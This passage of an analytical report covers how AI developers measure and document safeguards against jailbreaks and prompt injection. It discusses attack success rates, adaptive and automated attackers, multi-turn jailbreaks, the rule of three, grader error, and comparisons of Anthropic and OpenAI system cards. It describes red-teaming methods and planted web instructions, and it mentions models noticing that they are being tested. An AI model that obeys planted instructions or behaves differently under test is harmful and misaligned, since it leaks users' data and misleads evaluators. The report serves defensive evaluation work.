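Early partners also tested the classifier, but their results measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which measures precision, the share of flags that are correct. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier finds. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that figure also depends on the company's rules for banning people. The three figures are not interchangeable. For instance, the fal figure does not measure how many abusive images the classifier missed there.

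The card also reports results by age, race and sex, including the much lower detection rate for images tagged "Black". Rodriguez and colleagues write that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test images resemble those in real use, but they caution that US racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. They add that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish model cards. OpenAI therefore looks worse on this measure than companies that have disclosed nothing, which may discourage others from publishing such results.

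Stated limits can also help a company choose between mitigations. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers a model that classifies text by reasoning from a written policy. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can need a lot of time and computing power. A company with plenty of labelled data may decide to train its own classifier instead.

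### Results with and without mitigations

If a model gives no useful help with a chemical weapon, it may be refusing or may not know enough chemistry. Testing the finished product doesn't always show which. In early 2025, the research group FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should therefore report test results both with and without mitigations.

Tests without mitigations show what an attacker could get from the model by bypassing them or stealing the weights. If a developer omits these tests, nobody can judge how bad a failure of the mitigations would be. Tests with mitigations in place, including tests under attack, show whether the mitigations work. If a model seems safe only because its capabilities are limited, a developer who skips these tests has no evidence that the same mitigations would protect a more capable successor.

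FAR.AI illustrated this with four models of the time. It first asked them questions from WMDP-Chem, a set designed to measure potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
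| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if judged only on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with harmful requests far more often. Compliance alone isn't enough either, because o1 complied about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro but would be the more knowledgeable model if someone stole its weights and removed its refusals. FAR.AI concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer through an API as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure.

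The experiment illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence about the models. FAR.AI had no access to versions without mitigations, so it used questions harmless enough not to trigger the safety filters. Answering such questions correctly is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon. FAR.AI also described its risk thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, as arbitrary.

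Developers who report a result "without mitigations" should say which mitigations they removed, because a model with its classifiers switched off but its refusal training intact is very different from one that was never trained to refuse. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticised Anthropic for testing "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term.

Two figures may also be too few for a product with several layers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing mitigations both separately and together, because separate tests locate weaknesses and combined tests show how the layers interact. Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each stop 90 of 100 attacks. About one attack gets past both if their failures are unrelated, but ten do if both miss the same attacks, perhaps because neither can read a certain encoding. Only a combined test can distinguish these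 cases, since the separate results are identical. Each configuration that customers use also needs its own result, which Claude Cowork's users lack if they leave auto mode off.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of most of these layers. It can't close a downloader's account or monitor conversations on someone else's computer. People can remove the filters and refusals on purpose, and they may also weaken the refusals by accident while adapting the model to another task. Documentation that describes the developer's hosted version can therefore mislead people who download the model.

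In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% of the models had what they counted as safety-specific fields. That share may well be too high, because they searched for keywords as general as "capabilities" and "environment". Popular models weren't better documented. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these keywords a card contained. Many safety sections described no tests and gave only a general warning, such as that the model may generate harmful content.

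Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" with fields for the risks of open weights. The developer would record whether tests confirmed that further training can bypass the mitigations, how little training that takes, and whether someone can remove the mitigations by editing the weights directly. The card would also include an estimate of the effort a bypass requires. A company could use that estimate to decide whether the built-in refusals offer any real protection against the attackers it expects.

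The card would apply to only one release. Anyone who trains the model further, merges it with another or distils it (trains a new model on its outputs) would have to test safety again and update or replace the card. They could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. Chae and colleagues also want developers to disclose any other models that influenced training. A model trained on the outputs of another company's chatbot may have inherited that chatbot's refusal behaviour, including gaps that nobody has tested.

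These requirements are sensible, but the paper also treats benchmark results as optional and less important than a model's training history, which is doubtful. The history helps to explain a failure, but a company can't tell from "trained with human feedback" whether the model will refuse a disguised request. The proposed card has other fields for observed behaviour in such cases, and those matter most for mitigations. A hobbyist who adapts a model over a weekend is unlikely to have the resources to repeat a full safety evaluation, so a statement that nobody has tested the adapted version may be the most that others can expect.

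Companies that use open-weight models can add their own classifiers, tool limits and monitoring. The entry should therefore separate the mitigations that come with the weights from those the company has to supply, and specify which were running during the published tests.

### The fields of a mitigation entry

Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposed adding a tenth section, on security, to the nine in the original model card. It would have five parts:

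- the risk of attack, given the sensitivity of the data, who has access and what attackers could gain
- the sources of the training and test data, and any measures against tampering
- protections applied to the model itself, with the methods used and how far the developer applied them
- defences against copying the model or extracting its data, such as limits on the number of queries
- security tests and their results

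The proposal is for machine learning in general, and none of its five parts mentions jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of it records which protections a developer has applied, not how well they work. Appel warns that attackers can read a public security section too, and that the people who write the documentation may lack the information they need, which could make it incomplete or false. Appel suggests comparing how well systems documented with and without the new section withstand the same attacks, which would test whether writing it leads developers to build safer systems.

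A language model's documentation needs a separate entry for each mitigation. For the email assistant, it might look like this:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The attacks it should stop, and those it isn't meant to stop | Stops planted instructions from sending private mail to strangers; does nothing about false summaries |
| Position | Where it acts and what it can see | Acts just before sending; checks only the recipient's address |
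| Coverage | Versions, products and users it protects, and any exemptions | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 on the web; on by default |
| Operator | Who runs it, and who can change it or switch it off | The developer runs it; a customer's administrator can switch it off |
| Response | What happens when it detects something | The user sees the message and must approve it |
| Results | Tests with and without it, its false positives, and the date | Private mail leaked in 14 of 200 attacks without it and 3 of 200 with it; it interrupted 6% of ordinary emails; 20 April |
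| Known limits | Ways it fails, and what nobody has tested | Users may approve without reading; no protection if the attacker is already a contact; calendar invitations not tested |
| Conditions | What must stay true for the results to hold | Retest if the assistant gains another way to send data |

The operator field matters because a mitigation can work in tests and still not be running in deployment. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for its contractors' chats for eleven months, and no test of the classifiers would have revealed that. The entry should name whoever is responsible for checking that the mitigation is on. When customers run the mitigation, as with OpenAI's image classifier, they need instructions for setting it up and a warning about what happens if they don't.

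Documentation should describe each mitigation's known limits in enough detail for readers to act on them, rather than saying only that no system is perfect. For example, a company that learns its classifier can't read images can block image uploads until it has another defence. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* similarly argues that teams using child-safety classifiers can't build an adequate safety net without understanding a system's gaps.

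The conditions field resembles a practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which some developers have begun to write down their main safety claims with the evidence and assumptions behind each one. For Claude 4, Anthropic also listed operating requirements it had to keep meeting for the mitigations to stay effective. If a probe needs retraining for every new model version, that requirement would belong on such a list.

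## How should the performance of mitigations be measured and reported?

Readers of a mitigation's results need to know what the developer counted as an attack. According to the entry for the email assistant, private mail leaked in 14 of 200 attacks without the mitigation and in 3 of 200 with it. The developer may have tried 200 different attacks once each, or made 20 attempts on each of ten tasks. In the second case, all 14 leaks could come from one task that the assistant handles badly, and a company that never uses the assistant for that task would face little risk.

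### One attempt or many

The attack success rate per attempt is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, here 14 out of 200, or 7%. Most attackers can try again, so their chance of succeeding at least once matters too. Call the per-attempt rate p and the number of attempts k. If every attempt has the same chance and earlier attempts make no difference, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

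success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At 7% per attempt, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 52% of the time.

Some developers publish both rates, so readers can check the formula against real results. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and several other models on 1,130 attacks from the security company Gray Swan across 28 scenarios. The first three rows below come from that test, including the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The fourth row is an older Gray Swan result, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In the last two rows, the model operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and those for Opus 5 come from Anthropic.

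| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts (k) | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

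The formula's figure is too high in every row. Rounding could explain most of the gap in the first row, since a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%, but not the gaps in the others. The error also tends to grow with the number of attempts. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts, fairly close to the measured 33.6%, but it is far off after 100.

The last row shows the problem most clearly, because its average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of the tasks tested. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks, 2,800 in all, so a rate of 0.54% means about 15 successes. All of them were on the same task, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. On each of the other 13 tasks, all 200 attempts failed.

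A similar mixture could explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that a model resists every attack on 78 of 100 tasks, and that each attack on the other 22 succeeds 14% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is 3.1%, the same as Sol's. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed on about nine-tenths of the 22 tasks and none of the 78, for an overall rate of 19.7%. Attempts on the same task are not independent, because a task where the first attempt fails is more likely to be one of the 78, which makes the second attempt more likely to fail too.

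The formula could also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure may be more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first. Developers should therefore measure success within k attempts directly rather than calculate it from the per-attempt rate. They should publish both rates, the value of k, the number of tasks and how many of them the attacker broke at least once.

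Reporting only one of these rates can exaggerate an improvement. In Anthropic's coding test, the per-attempt rate fell more than tenfold, from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, but the number of tasks that the attacker broke within 200 attempts fell only from 23 to 13 out of 40. The number of broken tasks matters more to a company that expects someone to keep attacking its agent, while the per-attempt rate matters more when someone plants text on a public page that many agents will each read once. If 100,000 agents read the page and the rate is 0.2%, the attacker can expect to take over about 200 of them. The actual number could be very different because all the agents read the same text, which may work on nearly all of them or on none.

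### The same model in different settings

Opus 4.6 was much easier to attack in a graphical interface than in a coding environment, where every attempt failed. In Anthropic's later tests, the setting also changed which model looked safer. With extended thinking on and no extra mitigations, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in the coding test, slightly less often than attacks on Opus 5. In the browser test, they succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. A company that looked only at the coding results could choose the more vulnerable model for a browser agent.

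Anthropic's browser test consists of 129 web environments with planted attacks and allows ten attempts on each. Anthropic reported these results for Opus 4.8 in May 2026:

| Opus 4.8 in a browser | Attempts that succeeded | Environments broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on, no mitigations | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| Thinking on, with mitigations | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Thinking off, no mitigations | 17.8% | 46.5% |
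| Thinking off, with mitigations | 0% | 0% |

The mitigations helped a lot, but they are part of Anthropic's products, and VentureBeat points out that a company using the model through the bare API doesn't get them. It advises buyers to confirm in writing which figure applies to their own setup. The table also shows that thinking made Opus 4.8 easier to attack in a browser but harder to attack in the coding test, where it reduced the rate from 17.44% to 7.03%. Developers therefore can't assume that a setting that helps in one product will help in another.

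Changes to the test can be just as misleading. In 2025, Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without mitigations. It later replaced the attacks because Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all of them, and reported 31.5% for Opus 4.8 on the new set. GPT-5.6 Sol also has two results on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic reported 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 27.0% on an enlarged set of 1,810 attacks. Developers should give each edition of a test its own name or date, and retest older models if they want to show progress.

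The denominator of the attack success rate also matters. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic counted only planted instructions that the model saw. This is sensible, because an agent that gets lost before reaching the dangerous page would otherwise look safe. The result is the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent has read it. A company that wants the chance of a successful attack per browsing session also needs to estimate how often its agent will encounter one.

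### What zero successes prove

Opus 5 did better in the same browser test. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest protection, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. The true success rate could still be above zero, because an attack that works in one environment out of 200 could easily fail in all 129 that were tested.

If attacks succeed in a share p of all environments, the chance of seeing no successes in n of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 129 environments, the bound is about 2.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%. To claim a rate below 0.1% on this basis, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a success.

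Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 environments. The upper bound of 2.3%, which is 3 divided by 129, applies to the share of environments that an attacker can break within ten attempts. Dividing 3 by the total of 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but that bound would be invalid because ten attempts in one environment are not ten independent tests.

Even this bound assumes that the 129 environments are a fair sample of the attacks the agent will meet, which is doubtful. Anthropic said in May that professional red-teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. The July card gives the same results as the May card for Opus 4.8 without mitigations, so the attacks are probably the same. If so, the zero means that attacks written for an older model didn't get past auto mode. An attack designed to beat auto mode might do much better, and the rule of three can't estimate how much better.

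Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a mitigation has helped. In the graphical-interface test, attackers broke 50.0% of tasks within 200 attempts against Opus 4.8 with thinking on and no mitigations, and 57.1% with mitigations. The test had only 14 tasks, and Anthropic explains in a footnote that the whole increase came from one of them, where successes rose from zero to one in 200 attempts. Developers could make such results easier to read by printing the counts, here 7 and 8 out of 14, next to the percentages.

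Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the research cited for the first claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might distinguish instructions from data. Whoever is right, tests cover only specific cases, so a report that no attack succeeded should always include the number of tests, the kind of attacker and the version tested.

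### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

The simplest test is a fixed list of known attacks. It is easy to repeat and uses the same attacks on every model, so it is good for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. But developers can train their models on the listed attacks or similar ones, and the results are then weak evidence of how well the models resist new attacks.

NIST showed in January 2025 how large the difference can be, in an experiment described in *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, an article from the research organisation TAIRC. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, to develop new attacks on one set of tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Because the new attacks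 also worked on the held-back tasks, their success didn't depend on details of the tasks used to develop them. The experiment used one model of that time, so the 81% rate can't be assumed for current models, but a developer who had tested only the existing attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk.

TAIRC also cites Zhan and colleagues, who tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection. Attacks adapted to each defence got past all eight, with success rates above 50%.

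OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show a smaller gap of the same kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August version, reports a perfect score against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI also trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against an earlier version of Sol. The versions differ slightly, but the perfect score probably reflects the age of the attacks more than the strength of the model. OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because its recent models do too well on it.

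GPT-Red is a flawed measure of robustness because OpenAI also uses it to train its models to resist attacks. Between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of indirect attacks in OpenAI's GPT-Red tests fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Part of the difference arises because the GPT-Red rates are for single attempts and the Gray Swan rates allow 15, but Astra may also have become especially good at resisting the kind of attacker it trained against. To address this problem in its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI takes half the prompts from an attacker that it didn't use to generate training data. Every developer who trains against an automated attacker should do the same and report the results for the two halves separately.

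Adaptive attacks vary in strength, so a success rate of zero can reflect a weak attacker rather than an effective mitigation. For its coding test, Anthropic used Shade, a tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade at first found no successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic could have reported that result, but it worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger version, which succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 with thinking on.

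That stronger attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test, and it got 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely have either advantage, so the result may overstate the danger. But Shade had practised on older models and not on Opus 4.8, so the result may also understate it. Another test would be needed to tell which effect is larger. The documentation should state which model the attacker practised on, whether the mitigations were running during practice, and how many attempts it had.

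### One message or a conversation

Many benchmarks allow a jailbreaker only one message, which leaves out attacks that develop over a conversation. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with both single messages and conversations in May 2026. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers.

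The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% in conversation. It rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe if judged on single messages, but attacks in conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. For eight of the 15 models, the single-message and conversation rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

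All three of Amazon's Nova models, however, did better in conversation, and the rate for Nova Lite fell by 34.74 points. Allowing more messages can't make an attacker's job harder, since the attacker could send the best single message and stop. The two tests must therefore have differed in more than length, perhaps in the kinds of harmful request or the methods of attack, so it is difficult to say how much of Gemini's increase came from the extra messages.

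The conversation results are also less precise than 6,986 independent attacks would make them. The attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, and warn that the rankings may change with new versions. Their results are good evidence that developers should report both kinds of test, but weaker evidence about which product is safest.

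A setting that customers may never see can matter more than the choice of model. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reduced its success rate in conversation by 44.83 points. Conley and Chang want developers to publish the effect of such settings and break down results by attack method, because an acceptable average can hide one method that nearly always works.

### What an attack costs

Evaluators could report the attempts, time or money needed for a first success instead of a success rate, which doesn't show whether an attacker would have the time and money to keep trying. OpenAI does something similar for jailbreaks, plotting the share of cases in which the model withstands every attack as the number of attempts increases. The curve would also show whether extra attempts stop helping the attacker, which can happen when no attack works on the remaining tasks.

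Detection also makes attacks harder. Suppose that a jailbreak attempt succeeds 3.1% of the time and that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a ban. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with one account has about a 24% chance of success before being banned. If better monitoring raises the chance of a ban to 50% per failed attempt, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 6%. A table of per-attempt success rates would not show this improvement, because that rate is 3.1% in both cases. Developers who rely on bans should therefore publish how quickly they detect attackers and how easily a banned person can open another account.

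The time an attack takes is a useful measure when the attackers are people. "Two specialists found a universal jailbreak after 40 hours" is more informative than "the model was difficult to jailbreak". Time is still a rough measure, because a less skilled team might need 400 hours and a lucky one might need four. FAR.AI has published results in terms of cost.

Estimates of the effort an attack requires can also go out of date quickly. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend weeks on it, but anyone who reads about it can then use it with almost no effort. Developers should state whether an estimate refers to finding an attack or to repeating a known one. For indirect prompt injection, they should also consider how many victims one planted text can reach, since a week's work may be worthwhile to an attacker if thousands of agents will read the text.

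### The price for ordinary users

A mitigation that blocks every web page stops all attacks on a browser agent but makes the agent useless. Reports should therefore give the false-positive rate alongside the attack success rate, with both measured using the same version and settings.

Without the false-positive rate, readers can't judge the developer's choices. In the coding test, 2.09% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with mitigations, compared with 0.43% against its predecessor. Anthropic thought Opus 4.8 had the better balance between robustness and false positives. It may be right, but it published figures only for robustness. OpenAI similarly reports that its cybersecurity mitigations for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and that they can interfere with harmless users' work.

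Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem, because attacks are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 web pages contains a planted instruction, and a classifier catches 95% of these pages but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million pages, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 harmless pages. More than 99% of its warnings would be false, and users would probably learn to ignore them.

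An agent may also read many pages during one task. If the errors are independent, the formula for repeated attacks applies here too. With a false-positive rate of 1% per page, an agent that reads 50 pages has a 39.5% chance of at least one unnecessary interruption. Developers should therefore report the share of ordinary tasks that a mitigation disrupts, as well as the share of pages or messages it wrongly flags.

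They also need to know how the agent performs without the mitigation. AgentDojo, the environment in NIST's experiment, has 97 ordinary user tasks and 629 security tests. TAIRC notes that advanced models failed many of the ordinary tasks even when nobody was attacking them. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks without a mitigation and 66% with it, the mitigation accounts for only four of the 34 failures in every 100 tasks. TAIRC also recommends recording delays and the extra work for human reviewers.

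### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A person or program has to decide whether each attack worked. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks what happened in the environment, for example whether a file left the computer. This is reliable when the attacker's goal is a definite action. Jailbreaks are harder to judge, because a model may give an answer that sounds dangerous but is useless, or help with only part of the request. Developers often use another AI model to grade the answers.

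Grader errors matter most when true successes are rare. Suppose attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, and the grader recognises 90% of successes but also marks 0.5% of failures as successes. The measured rate would be about 0.68%, more than three times the true rate. Allowing many attempts makes this worse. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never fails has a 63% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI acknowledges in its August card that when the attacker budget is high, both the model and the grader have to withstand every attack. It calls those results directional and not definitive.

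People can check a grader's work without reading every attempt. If there are 15 apparent successes in 2,800 attempts, a person can read all 15 and a random sample of the apparent failures. The documentation should report how often the grader labeled failures as successes and successes as failures, and who checked the labels.

Using the same grader throughout makes comparisons fairer but doesn't remove the grader's errors. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, describes a benchmark that uses one grader to score models on ordinary harmful requests and then on the same kind of requests with jailbreaks. The average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 points under attack. If the grader is equally strict in both tests, its strictness doesn't affect this difference, but trouble grading the odd formats and role-plays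 that jailbreaks produce would distort it. MLCommons planned to improve the grader's accuracy for the next version.

The developer also has to define a successful attack. TAIRC distinguishes between a model that repeats a planted instruction, one that tries to carry it out but is stopped by another mitigation, and one that completes the harmful action. In the second case, the model fails but the product still prevents the harm. Counting all three as successful attacks would hide the value of limits on tools, while counting only the last would hide how often the agent depends on them. Reporting each separately avoids both problems.

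### A complete entry for a browser agent

The entry below combines the fields for attacks and mitigations, using Claude Opus 5 in Claude Cowork as the example. The test results and product details are Anthropic's, and the statistical ranges are calculated from its counts. The entry lacks two important figures, the result with auto mode off and the false-positive rate. A complete entry should state such gaps, because a reader might mistake an empty field for a good result. The results don't apply to later models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

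| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | A web page contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015, March 2025) |
| Version, product and date | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Cowork; card of July 2026 |
| Tester | Anthropic, using attacks by professional red-teamers |
| Precondition | The attacker can put text on a page that the agent reads, and needs no access to the user's account |
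| Consequence | The agent may send out private data or take actions the user didn't request. The danger is greatest when it can both read private data and act for the user |
| Mitigation | Probes inspect what the agent reads and flag planted instructions. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions |
| Operator | Anthropic runs the probes in all Cowork sessions; auto mode is optional |
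| Result without mitigations | Thinking on: 3.70% of attempts and 11 of 129 environments (95% range: about 5% to 15% of environments). Thinking off: 4.30% of attempts and 15 of 129 environments |
| Result with probes only | Not tested, although this is what users get with auto mode off |
| Result with auto mode | No successes in 129 environments, with thinking on or off (upper bound: about 2.3% of environments) |
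| False positives | Not published; the entry needs the share of ordinary browsing tasks interrupted, with auto mode on and off |
| Test conditions | Ten attempts per environment; the agent always saw the attack; a program checked whether it worked; the environments were not in the training data |
| Known limits | The attacks probably date from tests of Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or auto mode. The results don't cover the bare API or attackers with more than ten attempts |
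| Status | Partly mitigated. Test again after any change to the model, the probes, the classifier or the agent's tools |

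## What do developers publish now?

Anthropic repeated its browser test in September 2026 for the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and again left out the result with probes alone, so Cowork users who leave auto mode off still have no figure for their risk. The omission is odd in a card of more than 200 pages that otherwise covers attacks in great detail.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through its card section by section. The main headings on attacks match those in the September card, so the September card is a fair guide to the format Anthropic uses now.

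### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

| Question | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacks? | Harmful requests in one message and in conversation; jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks; indirect prompt injection | Jailbreaks, including those aimed at cyberattacks; indirect prompt injection |
| Fixed or adaptive? | Both, with a warning that fixed lists can give false security | Both; the automated attacker, GPT-Red, also helps to train the models |
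| By product and number of attempts? | Coding and graphical interface: 200 attempts per task. Browser: 10. Gray Swan's attacks: 1, 10 and 15 | Gray Swan's attacks: 15. Jailbreak resistance plotted against the number of attempts. Connectors tested separately until OpenAI dropped that test |
| Mitigations on or off? | Coding and graphical interface: probes off and on. Browser: no mitigations and auto mode | For GPT-5.6's cybersecurity mitigations, a comparison with earlier ones: roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity blocked |
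| Which limits? | Classifiers not perfectly robust; browser attacks first written for an older model; behavioural audit thin on multi-agent and very long tasks | Graders can err when attackers get many attempts; models may notice that they are in a test; Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The most useful difference is in the fourth row. Anthropic ran the same attacks with the probes off and on, which shows what the probes add. In coding, they cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. In the graphical interface, they made no measurable difference, since two of 2,800 attempts succeeded with or without them. OpenAI's tenfold improvement is harder to use without a starting point, because it could mean going from 2% to 20% or from 9% to 90%.

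Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.6 card a light read and said it lacks a lot of what Anthropic includes. But much of Anthropic's extra length is unrelated to attacks. Its September card has about 40 pages on capabilities and 27 on the model's welfare, compared with nine on prompt injection and four on tests of the cybersecurity mitigations under attack.

Those four pages describe an automated attacker that can call the protected model up to 400 times, detect when a request is blocked, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attacker reached a concrete goal. Anthropic also reports how much effort its contracted testers made. One firm spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests.

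Anthropic says it found no evidence in this testing of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It rates severity by how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily an attacker can find the technique. A jailbreak can fall short of "critical" because it works on only a few tasks, so this finding does not rule out serious ones.

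Anthropic's model names are also harder to follow than they should be. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different mitigations. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive mitigations according to the summary, but none according to the introduction. In the chapter on harmful requests, the two names distinguish results on the bare API from results on claude.ai, but the main table labels both "Fable 5.1". Anyone quoting a figure from this card needs to check the configuration given next to it, because the name alone doesn't identify the configuration.

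### Which model answered?

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can pass it to an older model. For cybersecurity requests, the fallback is Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic first included these fallbacks in all its prompt injection results in the September card, and they changed the results a great deal.

In the coding test, testers sent their requests to Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the 9.26% in the table above almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. The same effect appears in Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5. Anthropic reported a coding attack success rate of 0.45% for Mythos 5 in July and 9.70% for Fable 5 in September, with Opus 4.8 answering 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5.

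Fable 5.1 itself may still be vulnerable. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and those that got through may have been milder. Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, which may be why it does so well against one of them.

Including the fallback was still the right choice, because customers get it too. The classifier presumably intervenes much less often in ordinary coding work than in a test full of planted attacks, but it intervenes at the moments when robustness matters. The results show that one mitigation can weaken another, because a classifier meant to stop cyber misuse hands the conversation to a model that is more easily fooled by planted instructions. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through a fallback. Across the four models tested, only one attack got past auto mode, and it did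 so after Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Google, Meta and the Chinese open-weight developers

Google DeepMind publishes its full evaluation results and mitigation plans in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for example, is meant to give essential information on known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance.

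The longer report on Gemini 3 Pro explains more of the reasoning. To decide which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers to worry about, Google DeepMind drew up scenarios from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It says its estimates of the harm are "highly uncertain" because there is little past data, and it uses them mainly to set priorities. A customer who reads only a card could miss this kind of caveat.

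Meta has changed the form of its documents. According to Fortune, its April 2025 card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety experts criticised both. For its later model Muse Spark, Meta issued a separate Safety & Preparedness Report. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines that report alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Samadi tests whether each document lets an outsider follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and then to the residual risk. A document that fails this test can still be candid and detailed, but it gives the reader the developer's judgement and only part of the evidence for it.

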